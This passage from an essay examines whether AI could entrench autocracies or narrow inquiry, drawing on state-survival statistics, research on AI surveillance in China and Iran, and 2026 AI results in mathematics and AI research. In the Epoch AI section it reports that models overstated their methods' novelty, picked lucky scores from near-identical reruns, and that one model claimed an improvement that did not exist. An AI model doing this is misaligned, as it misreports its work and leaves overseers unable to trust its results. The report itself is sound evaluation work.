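Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), by contrast, conclude in *The vulnerability of aging states* that a state's risk of ending rises for about the first two centuries and then stays roughly level. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. For each age, it divides the number of states that ended at that age by the number that had survived to it. The pattern appeared in both of their databases, one of 324 states from between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE and another of 291 societies (Resilience, *States have a shelf life of about 200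 years*, 2024).

The two patterns can produce the same average lifespan but different risks of a state ending at any given age. In the example below, states with a constant risk have a 0.45% chance of ending each year. For ageing states, the yearly risk starts at 0.1%, rises steadily to 0.7% at age 200 and stays there. The figures for ageing states are invented, but they also give an average lifespan of nearly 220 years.

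| | Constant risk | Risk that rises for 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exit rate in the first year | 0.45% | 0.1% |
| Exit rate after 200 years | 0.45% | 0.7% |
| Chance of lasting 100 years | 63% | 78% |
| Chance of lasting 500 years | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Chance that a 200-year-old state lasts another 100 | 63% | 50% |

A forecaster who used the constant rate would therefore overestimate the risk that new regimes will fall and underestimate it for old ones. A government that used AI to seize power would be a new regime, so if Scheffer and colleagues are right, it could expect a fairly safe first few decades even without special technology.

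Arbesman's own data suggest that empires become more likely to end as they age. Only two of his 41 empires ended within 50 years, while a constant rate of collapse predicts about eight. Young empires may be safer, or states that collapse after ten years may seldom grow large enough for anyone to list them as empires. The same bias could affect the newer study, because short-lived states leave fewer records, but it would not easily explain why the risk keeps rising into a state's second century.

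A second source of error works in the opposite direction. Fragile states tend to fall first, so the average risk of collapse among the survivors should drop over time even if no individual state becomes safer. Scheffer and colleagues found that the average risk rises, so the risk to individual states may rise faster than the averages suggest.

The results also depend on what counts as an end. According to *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), the larger database includes full collapses, but also changes of dynasty and Rome's transition from republic to empire. Many of these changes would not have ended a freeze in institutions or ideas. Kemp also left out 30 societies because their dates or status as states were too uncertain. Two of them, Elam and Venice, are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data, at about 2,000 and 1,000 years. Leaving out such cases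 makes old states look more fragile than they were.

Researchers disagree about why states might age. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth for an elite. One possible sign of aging is a loss of resilience, meaning slower recovery from each new crisis. Archaeologists have found this pattern among the Pueblo farmers of what is now the American Southwest before several breakdowns between about 700 and 1285. Hanson added the study to *Will World Government Rot?* as support for his view that large systems decay.

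Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, blame the cost of administration. In their model, an empire's territory grows at this yearly rate:

Growth rate = r × (1 − e^(αt))

Here r is how fast the empire would expand without the burden, t is the number of years since its territory peaked (negative before the peak), and α is how fast the burden grows. For Britain they estimate α at about 7% a year, so the burden doubles about every ten years. The British Colonial Service grew at a similar pace, from about 1,000 officials around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. With suitable parameter values, the curve follows the rise and fall of 14 empires, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany.

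The good fit is weak evidence for the explanation. The burden in the formula grows with time whatever happens to the empire, even if the empire shrinks, so the model assumes eventual collapse. All 14 empires had also already fallen when Roman and colleagues chose them. For the Qing, they support the theory with state spending that rose by about 2% a year, but much of that money went on fighting rebellions, so the spending was as much a symptom of breakdown as a cause.

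Ciliberti's results don't fit a smooth decline very well either. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their largest size and stayed there until they ended. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably before they ended. The Soviet Union fits the first pattern, since it kept nearly all its territory until its last two years. People watching a frozen state from outside may therefore get little warning before it collapses.

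In the studies by Arbesman and by Scheffer and colleagues, states' exit rates stay level or rise with age. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" requires a regime whose exit rate keeps halving. Individual exceptions may exist, but states in general have not shown this pattern.

### States without outsiders

None of these states was global. Japan faced the Americans, the Ming the Manchus, and the Qing the European powers, while Soviet leaders could see how people lived in the West. Where no invader ended a regime, its own subjects or officials did, often helped by foreign weapons, money or examples. Historians have no case of a state without an outside world, so they can't say how quickly one would decay or how long its people would put up with it.

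That situation could still arise. Taagepera, in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, calculates that the effective number of separate states, weighted by population, has fallen from about a thousand to 15 over five thousand years. If the trend continued, one state would rule the world around the year 4000. The extrapolation is too long to be a reliable forecast, but it gives some reason to doubt that a world state can never arise.

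The same problem limits the lifespan statistics. An annual exit rate of 0.45% combines invasion, rebellion, disputed successions, bankruptcy and everything else that has brought down an empire. Suppose for simplicity that these risks add up, and that AI could remove 90% of the total. The rate would fall to about 0.045%, and half of these states would last about 1,500 years or more. If AI removed 99%, half would last about 15,000 years or more. For a state to have an even chance of lasting a million years, AI would have to remove all but about one part in 6,500 of the total risk.

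The risks a state faces affect one another. Lost wars have often set off revolutions, so a state with no foreign enemies might face fewer rebellions too. It might also decay further than any earlier state, because no neighbour could take advantage of its weakness. We can't tell from the historical record which effect would be stronger, or whether AI could remove the old causes of collapse without adding new ones. But we can tell that to last a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of ending thousands of times lower than that of even the most durable empires.

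## Whether AI removes the information problems of autocracy

Many regimes have fallen partly because their rulers didn't know what people really thought of them. The economist Ronald Wintrobe explained why in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), calling the problem the dictator's dilemma. The more harshly a ruler punishes disloyalty, the more carefully people hide it, so a ruler whom everyone fears can't tell supporters from enemies.

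Suppose that 40% of a country's people oppose its ruler. If critics face no penalty, about 40% will say so in a survey. If they could lose their jobs, perhaps 10% will, and if they could go to prison, almost nobody will. Harsher punishments make the ruler look more popular, although nobody has changed their mind. The economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting one's views under such pressure preference falsification. It also misleads citizens about one another, so a regime can look secure until a protest shows people how many others agree with them.

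AI might help autocrats detect hidden opposition by tracking what people do instead of asking what they think. A system that combined data on messages, purchases, movements and friendships could perhaps identify opponents who would never admit their views. If that worked, future rulers would be much harder to surprise than past ones.

### A hundred organizers among a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that using AI to identify a regime's opponents can work on a whole population. Such a system estimates how risky each person is, and officials must choose the score at which they treat someone as a threat. If they set the threshold low, they catch many innocent people, who may turn against the regime, but if they raise it, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

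Consider a city of a million people, of whom 100 are organizing protests:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers caught | 90 | 60 |
| Organizers missed | 10 | 40 |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Innocent people flagged | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an organizer | 0.9% | 5.7% |

Raising the threshold removes 9,000 false alarms but leaves 30 more organizers undetected, and about 94% of the people on the list are still innocent. For half the people on the list to be organizers, a system that caught 90 organizers could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 11,000.

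Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but that is true only if the error rates stay the same. A system that caught 90 organizers and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would raise just ten false alarms. Their case depends on their reasons for thinking that AI won't become that accurate.

One reason is that people adapt once they know which signals the police look for. They use coded language, move to private chats or leave their phones at home, so the system keeps looking for things they no longer do. Officials also distort the data, suppressing alerts when their superiors demand stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors demand vigilance.

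In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang adds that repression deprives AI of examples to learn from, and calls this the "authoritarian data problem". According to an early abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the more repression there is, the less useful information the training data contain and the worse the AI performs. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, says in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that this could matter most in a crisis. People who have been censoring themselves suddenly speak out, and a model that has seen few such statements fails to recognize them.

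*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang 2023) points out that autocracies may be able to fill part of this gap with data from freer countries. Foreign data could help a model recognize common forms of political criticism, but it would help less with new local jokes or code words.

### China's algorithm registry and the end of zero-covid

Anastasopoulos and Lian take most of their evidence from China. Since March 2022, its internet regulator has required major platforms to register recommendation systems that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Companies have to file key details, assess their own systems, and update their filings when the systems change. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were among the first to appear in the public registry.

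Anastasopoulos and Lian read a lot into the registry when they treat it as evidence of a continual struggle over how much error the state can tolerate. The registry shows that Beijing wants to know how companies set up these systems, but a filing about a video feed doesn't reveal how many innocent people the police are willing to investigate.

Their other main example is the "health code" that China used during the pandemic. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a change of colour could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home. Errors sent some people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to keep them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

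That November, people in several cities protested against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. On 7 December, Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation of its rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people resist and then abruptly loosens it.

The episode shows that a government with exceptional surveillance can misjudge public anger and have to reverse a major policy in a hurry. It is weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma. Much of the anger had nothing to do with false alarms, because lockdowns confined whole neighbourhoods regardless of people's codes. The economy was also under strain, and a more contagious variant of the virus was spreading faster than the controls could contain it. The Henan officials deliberately entered false results rather than choosing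 a bad threshold, and a more accurate system would not have prevented that.

The Communist Party also stayed in power and punished some of the protesters. One reversal can't show how often such cycles happen, or whether they make a regime more likely to fall. Being able to drop an unpopular policy quickly may even have helped the Party.

### Facial recognition and local protests

Earlier evidence suggested that AI does help China's government prevent protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local governments bought. Police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area, mostly in the following three months.

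Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would not show whether it works. The researchers instead used weather that makes protests more likely, since it doesn't depend on what the police have bought. In areas where the police had already built up more AI, the same weather led to less unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. This suggests that the police systems themselves reduced unrest, rather than the wealth or modernity of the areas that bought them.

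The companies that supplied the police benefited too. Within two years of their first contract from an area with recent unrest, they were producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues suggest that control and innovation can reinforce each other, because unrest leads the police to buy AI, the contracts give companies money and data, and the companies' better products strengthen the police.

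This cycle matters for stagnation because Caplan expected closed regimes to fall behind technologically. If the cycle is strong enough, a government could keep its political system fixed while the country's technology advanced. But Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its success in AI mainly to repression. They also describe most of the new products as small inventions.

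Their study measures unrest rather than opinions. Police can use facial recognition to identify who attended a protest, which discourages people from going to the next one, but they can't use it to learn what those who stay at home think. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect. The two works therefore conflict less than their titles suggest.

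Deterring unrest could even make the dictator's dilemma worse. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news of local unrest helps Beijing learn what local officials would rather hide. If cameras deter protests, Beijing loses that information.

### Protests under heavier surveillance

More recent evidence gives less support to the idea that AI makes autocracies secure. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni et al., 2026) reports that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent, even as digital control has deepened. People still protest about unpaid wages, land seizures, pollution and corruption. Surveillance makes it harder to organize anonymously, but it doesn't resolve these grievances.

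This doesn't contradict the results in *AI-tocracy*. Suppose a weak economy would raise a city's protests from 100 a year to 150, but AI prevents 30 of them. The city still has 120 protests, more than before. Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance may be preventing some dissent. To measure how much, researchers would have to use newer data to repeat the comparison between areas.

Iran is a more extreme case, and it shows that a government can be badly informed about its people and still survive if enough armed men obey it. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government installed AI-equipped street cameras after the 2022 protests to identify women who broke its dress code. Women kept defying the code, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The cameras didn't prevent the uprising, but the regime survived it by using live ammunition and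 foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

AI may do more for governments that are still becoming autocratic than for established autocracies. China built its network of neighbourhood committees, local police stations and informers over decades before it added digital tools. Carrozza and colleagues argue that other governments can now buy much of this capacity ready-made, and that the equipment is hard to remove even if the government that bought it loses power. AI might therefore increase the number of autocracies even if it did little to help established ones last longer.

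### Whether AI could replace officials

Rulers depend on officials for most of what they know about their countries, and officials have reasons to mislead them. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain the provinces couldn't spare, and more than 30 million people starved. Later leaders judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, so those officials manipulated the growth statistics.

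Some writers expect AGI to solve autocracy's information problems by replacing officials with software that reports honestly and does exactly what the leader wants. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, argue instead that AI could automate parts of a bureaucracy but could not remove its underlying conflicts.

Part of their argument concerns goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s, an American public works agency had to choose between spending that would revive the economy and spending that would help unemployed people immediately. No calculation can determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Somebody has to decide, and similar choices come up at every level of government, often in cases the leader never considered.

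This is a good argument that AI couldn't find the objectively best policy. It is less convincing as a limit on dictators, who don't need the best policy. Human officials can't calculate it either, and a ruler might be satisfied with software that chose roughly as the ruler would.

Farrell and Shalizi also expect officials to manipulate AI just as they manipulate statistics. If a leader relied on AI to summarize each province's performance, governors could order their staff to write documents that made the summary more flattering. This problem will probably last as long as people supply the information. AI that collected its own data from cameras, bank records and sensors would give governors fewer opportunities, though they might still control where the sensors went.

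Their remaining concern is that statistical models do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, and may not flag a case as unusual. A good official who meets a case the rules didn't foresee may realize that the rules need to change, while an algorithm may just apply them. This objection seems the most likely of theirs to weaken as AI improves, because it depends on how models learn and not on what people want. A regime that had stopped most social and technological change would also face fewer unfamiliar cases.

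Censorship could create blind spots that more capable models would not remove. Chinese developers train their models to avoid direct answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. If officials came to rely on models like these to explain policy and summarize problems, they might not learn about those that conflicted with official doctrine. A ruler could give a few trusted people an uncensored model, but its input would still be reports from officials who had used the censored one.

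### Whether cheap follow-up would be enough

False alarms matter less if the police can check them cheaply. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) notes that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 people. A future government could assign an AI agent to every citizen at a fraction of the cost.

At the Stasi's ratio, a city of a million would have had about 17,000 employees and informants. Even they could have looked into 10,000 false alarms, so the number in the worked example is not prohibitive. AI could go further and check each case several times. Suppose that every further check keeps 90% of the remaining organizers on the list and clears 99% of the innocent people. The result depends on whether the checks make independent mistakes:

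| | Organizers still on the list | Innocent people, if errors are independent | Innocent people, if a tenth always look guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 90 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After a second check | 81 | 100 | 1,090 |
| After a third check | 73 | 1 | 1,000 |

Some innocent people, such as an organizer's lawyer or a historian who reads banned books, might look guilty on every check. Easy follow-up therefore makes the dilemma much smaller without removing it, and each new check also lets some organizers go.

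Keeping the checks secret helps even more, because people who never learn that software flagged them have nothing to resent. The health code, by contrast, punished people before anyone had reviewed their cases. The backlash that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe comes mainly from acting on false alarms, so a patient regime could watch many people and still avoid much of the backlash if it punished few of them.

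The Stasi had many informants in 1989, but East Germany's government fell anyway. When tens of thousands of people marched through Leipzig that October, the security forces let them pass. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that surveillance does not ensure enforcement, because the people who carry out a regime's orders can shirk, disobey or change sides.

In a mass uprising, the difficulty is dealing with so many opponents rather than finding them. If 100,000 of the city's million people were ready to protest, the system with the lower threshold would correctly flag 90,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,000 others. More than 90% of the names on its list would be right, but the police would have 99,000 people to deal with.

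### Rulers who no longer need cooperation

Automated enforcement could remove this last obstacle. A ruler who needed neither people's work nor their obedience could set a very low threshold for suspicion and punish everyone the system flagged. The system would make as many mistakes as before, but they would do the ruler little harm.

A government can tolerate a huge number of false alarms from its surveillance when they fall on a group whose cooperation it doesn't need. In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur minority, and by common estimates they detained around a million people. Many of the detainees can't have been a threat to anyone, yet detaining them has not endangered Beijing's control of the region.

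A ruler in this position would have little reason to find out what the public thought. If the regime had also designed its citizens' preferences, there might be no hidden opposition. AI seems more likely to end the dictator's dilemma by making public opinion irrelevant than by revealing it.

Insiders would still matter, and surveillance of them would produce a much smaller share of false accusations. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 senior officials are plotting a coup. A system that catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag nine plotters and about ten loyal officials. Nearly half of those flagged would be plotters, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the city. This assumes the system is as accurate for officials as for the city, which may be optimistic, since there are few past plots to learn from and senior officials know how the system works. Wrongly accusing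 a general could also provoke the coup the ruler feared.

Officials may also resist surveillance. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, apparently because it was effective at detecting misconduct.

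Replacing those officials with AI would leave the ruler dependent on the engineers who maintained it. Gunitsky points out that these engineers could decide which threats to report, delay a warning by a few hours or switch off a recognition system during a coup, and that the ruler would lack the technical knowledge to notice. Many autocracies would have to rent their AI from foreign companies, whose governments could cut off access. If AI systems eventually maintained themselves, the ruler would no longer need the engineers, but no independent person would be left to check the systems' reports.

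## Whether AI narrows or widens inquiry

Research is one of the main ways a society discovers its mistakes. If AI led scientists to crowd into the same few topics, knowledge could stagnate under any kind of government, even if laboratories published more than ever. Stagnation here means a lasting halt in the growth of knowledge, not in political change.

People who disagree about AI's effect on research are often talking about different things:

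| | Meaning | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | How many results researchers produce | Papers or proofs per year |
| Novelty | How far a result departs from what people knew or believed | Whether it overturns something experts relied on |
| Breadth | How many different topics researchers study | How widely a field's papers spread across subjects |
| Understanding | How well people can explain a result and build on it | Whether they can adapt a proof to a new problem |

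An AI that proved a thousand variations on one theorem would produce many results but hardly broaden inquiry. If it overturned a famous conjecture, the result would be new, but it would not add to understanding if nobody could follow the proof.

### Scientists who use AI

The largest study of AI's effect on the breadth of research is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024). The updated version, which *Nature* accepted, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognize from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't.

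To measure breadth, the researchers placed the papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The diameter was typically 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. AI papers were concentrated in areas with plentiful data, and funding priorities made almost no difference.

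Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds" because many people build on one popular result without responding to each other.

But the study compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. Suppose other papers cover 100 topics and AI papers cover 95 of them. Science as a whole still covers 100, and it will cover fewer only if AI draws people away from the remaining five. Wording may also account for part of the gap, since a program that compares texts will rate abstracts as more similar if they all mention neural networks. The papers that cited a single AI paper also covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those that cited a single non-AI paper.

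Much of the AI in the study is also old. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories and became popular in the 1990s. Hao and colleagues call their results on generative AI preliminary and acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of AI from differences between the scientists who adopt it and those who don't.

Their figures on research teams could matter more in the long run. Teams that used AI averaged about two junior scientists, versus nearly three in other teams. If Planck was right that new ideas win partly because younger scientists replace older ones, hiring fewer of them could slow change. But junior scientists who used AI began leading projects 1.37 years sooner, so those who are hired might gain influence earlier.

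### Whether models give everyone the same ideas

AI could also narrow inquiry by making the same suggestions to everyone. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 language models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 15 newer models and 12 topics. Of 750 answers about time, 80.5% used the image of a river, while others used a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. The original team also shared answers from 43 models, of which 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. The answers had one dominant image and many rare ones rather than two groups.

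That doesn't make the models much more original. Schaeffer and colleagues measure variety as the number of equally common comparisons that would be just as varied:

Effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of each comparison. The effective number was 6.23 across all the answers, but many of these offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave just one, it was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so these figures overstate how uniform the models are in general.

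The similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues treated a score above 0.8 as a sign that two answers had converged. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8, because both answers responded to the same request. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so 750 people might do it nearly as often as the models.

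It matters more for inquiry whether people's own ideas become alike. In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some writers of very short stories see plot ideas from AI. Readers found the stories by these writers more creative on average, but the stories resembled one another more than those by unaided writers.

Later experiments had mixed results. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas more similar to one another's than people who used a different creativity tool did. In a much larger experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed example ideas to more than 800 people in over 40 countries before they wrote their own. When many of the examples came from AI, the group's ideas became more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. AI may therefore narrow the range of people's ideas when it supplies the starting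 point and widen it when it adds to a pool of examples. Qiu and colleagues also found mixed changes in ChatGPT conversations.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt reliably made the models' answers more varied. Researchers who think to reword their prompts can therefore get unusual suggestions more often, without waiting for new models.

### Better tools for old theories

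A field can also narrow because its existing theory works too well to give up. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, by Mohamed Mabrok of Qatar University, compares science to an algorithm that always takes the steepest step downhill. The algorithm stops at the bottom of the nearest valley, even if a deeper one lies beyond the next ridge. Scientists similarly stay with an existing theory because their training, funding and peer reviewers all favour improvements to methods they already use.

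One of Mabrok's examples is the theory of how wings produce lift. Engineers have relied on Martin Kutta's account for over a century, although it works only for wings with a single sharp trailing edge. In 2022, Haithem Taha and a co-author published a more general theory, using a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics that Kutta could have used. Taha had spent years studying the history and philosophy of mechanics, without publishing anything from that work, before he saw that the principle could be applied to lift.

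Mabrok worries that AI will make fields lose more by taking such detours. Suppose a field gets 10 results a year from its current theory. A better theory would yield 15 a year, but only after five years of learning without any results. The field loses 50 results by switching and recovers them over the next 10 years. If AI triples output under the current theory but not under the better one, the current theory yields 30 results a year and the field has no reason to switch.

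But if AI triples output under both theories, the field still recovers its losses in 10 years, and sooner if AI also shortens the learning. Mabrok's concern is therefore justified only if AI helps established theories more than their rivals. This is plausible, because models are trained on what scientists have already written, and established theories usually have more data. But Mabrok also gives reasons to expect the opposite. The training data include abandoned theories, and an AI has no career to protect and could match forgotten methods with current problems far more systematically than Taha could. His paper contains no measurements that would show which is right.

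### Expert beliefs that AI overturned

In 2026, AI results contradicted expert opinion several times in mathematics and theoretical computer science, two fields that Hao and colleagues left out. For example, AI overturned the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a belief about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed ETH, the conjecture that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

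In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ETH is false, and Anthropic soon released its own. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps that grows roughly as:

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive constant c. Researchers had used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to argue that many other problems were hard, such as finding a large group of people in a network who all know one another. Those arguments have lost their basis, so researchers have to reassess how hard each problem is.

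An internal Anthropic model had already disproved two related beliefs that month. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Experts thought that no method could do fundamentally better than n² steps for the first or n³ for the second. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The exponents fell from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

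These beliefs rested partly on failed attempts to disprove them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note that one of the blog's two authors wrote about two years earlier, calling both conjectures widely believed. His first reason for believing that 3SUM was hard was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, though he conceded that this was not mathematical evidence.

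In the summer, Anthropic's Fable helped to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map satisfies a simple condition everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse it. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it.

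None of this makes computers noticeably faster. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save only about 1.6% of the steps, even if each step took no longer than before. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

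The results are important because they contradicted expert opinion. A model that could only repeat the consensus in its training data would have produced arguments for ETH. But people had already posed all of these questions, some of them decades ago, and two companies applied their models to the same famous hypothesis at about the same time. The refutations are strong evidence that AI can produce novel answers, but they don't show that it will widen the range of questions.

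### Where AI reused old ideas

The research group Epoch AI found AI much less original on a task with no proof to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train language models. The researchers compared the results with a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen, where a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

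On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that it had.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments, which let them pick out lucky scores. If a score varies at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above average with no real improvement. The models' write-ups also overstated how new and useful their methods were. Newer models that already had information about the human invention did better but still couldn't match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

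Epoch AI has also tried AI on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models attempted 11 tasks, such as drafting short research articles, and could "not yet" automate the group's work. In November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that even the newest models did not meet the group's standard for employees on any of the tasks. In research, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

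Differences in feedback probably explain part of the contrast with mathematics. A proof checker rejects a wrong proof at once, and a wrong proof can't pass by luck, whereas a training experiment is slow, expensive and noisy. If so, AI will break with consensus most easily where a computer can check the answer, and inquiry could widen in mathematics while narrowing in history or sociology.

The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. AI companies used unreleased models for some of the mathematical results and announced their successes, but nobody outside the companies knows how many problems those models failed to solve. Epoch AI chose one invention in advance and reported what happened, but one case is not enough to tell whether AI usually fails at this kind of research. Owen and Bye expect progress to continue.

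### Answers that outrun understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually came with new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. A company that rushes to announce solutions can skip this process. The medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers would leave nobody to develop the ideas behind them.

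A week later, over 7,000 people had signed the declaration, but Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, had not. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics is in crisis but doesn't accept that everyone should put understanding first. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand things, while others mainly want to solve problems.

Gowers's own experience nevertheless supports part of the medallists' case. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered patterns in the differences between successive powers, which helped him understand the subject much better when he met it again later. A child who asked an AI for the proof would miss that benefit. More recently, his group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models then succeeded without such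 insights, which removed one of the group's main reasons for studying how people prove theorems, though Gowers still finds the question interesting.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully. He expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

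The autumn's results partly support his view. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler refutations of ETH within days of OpenAI's announcement, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another that appeared a month later. OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin studied the proof with several colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, then lectured on it. Aaronson writes on his blog that she probably now understands it as well as anyone.

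Experts will do this for a famous conjecture, but they can't for everything. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, and lists 1,665 for 2027. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 programme committee members, compared with about eight if there were 800 submissions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the increase to AI tools that let authors make progress on important problems without understanding them. AI may not account for the whole increase, but other conferences have grown quickly too, with submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rising from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

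STOC responded with experimental rules. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and every submission is public and carries its authors' names. An author must also explain the work in a 20-to-30-minute video. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides but not to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, though reviewers don't have to watch them.

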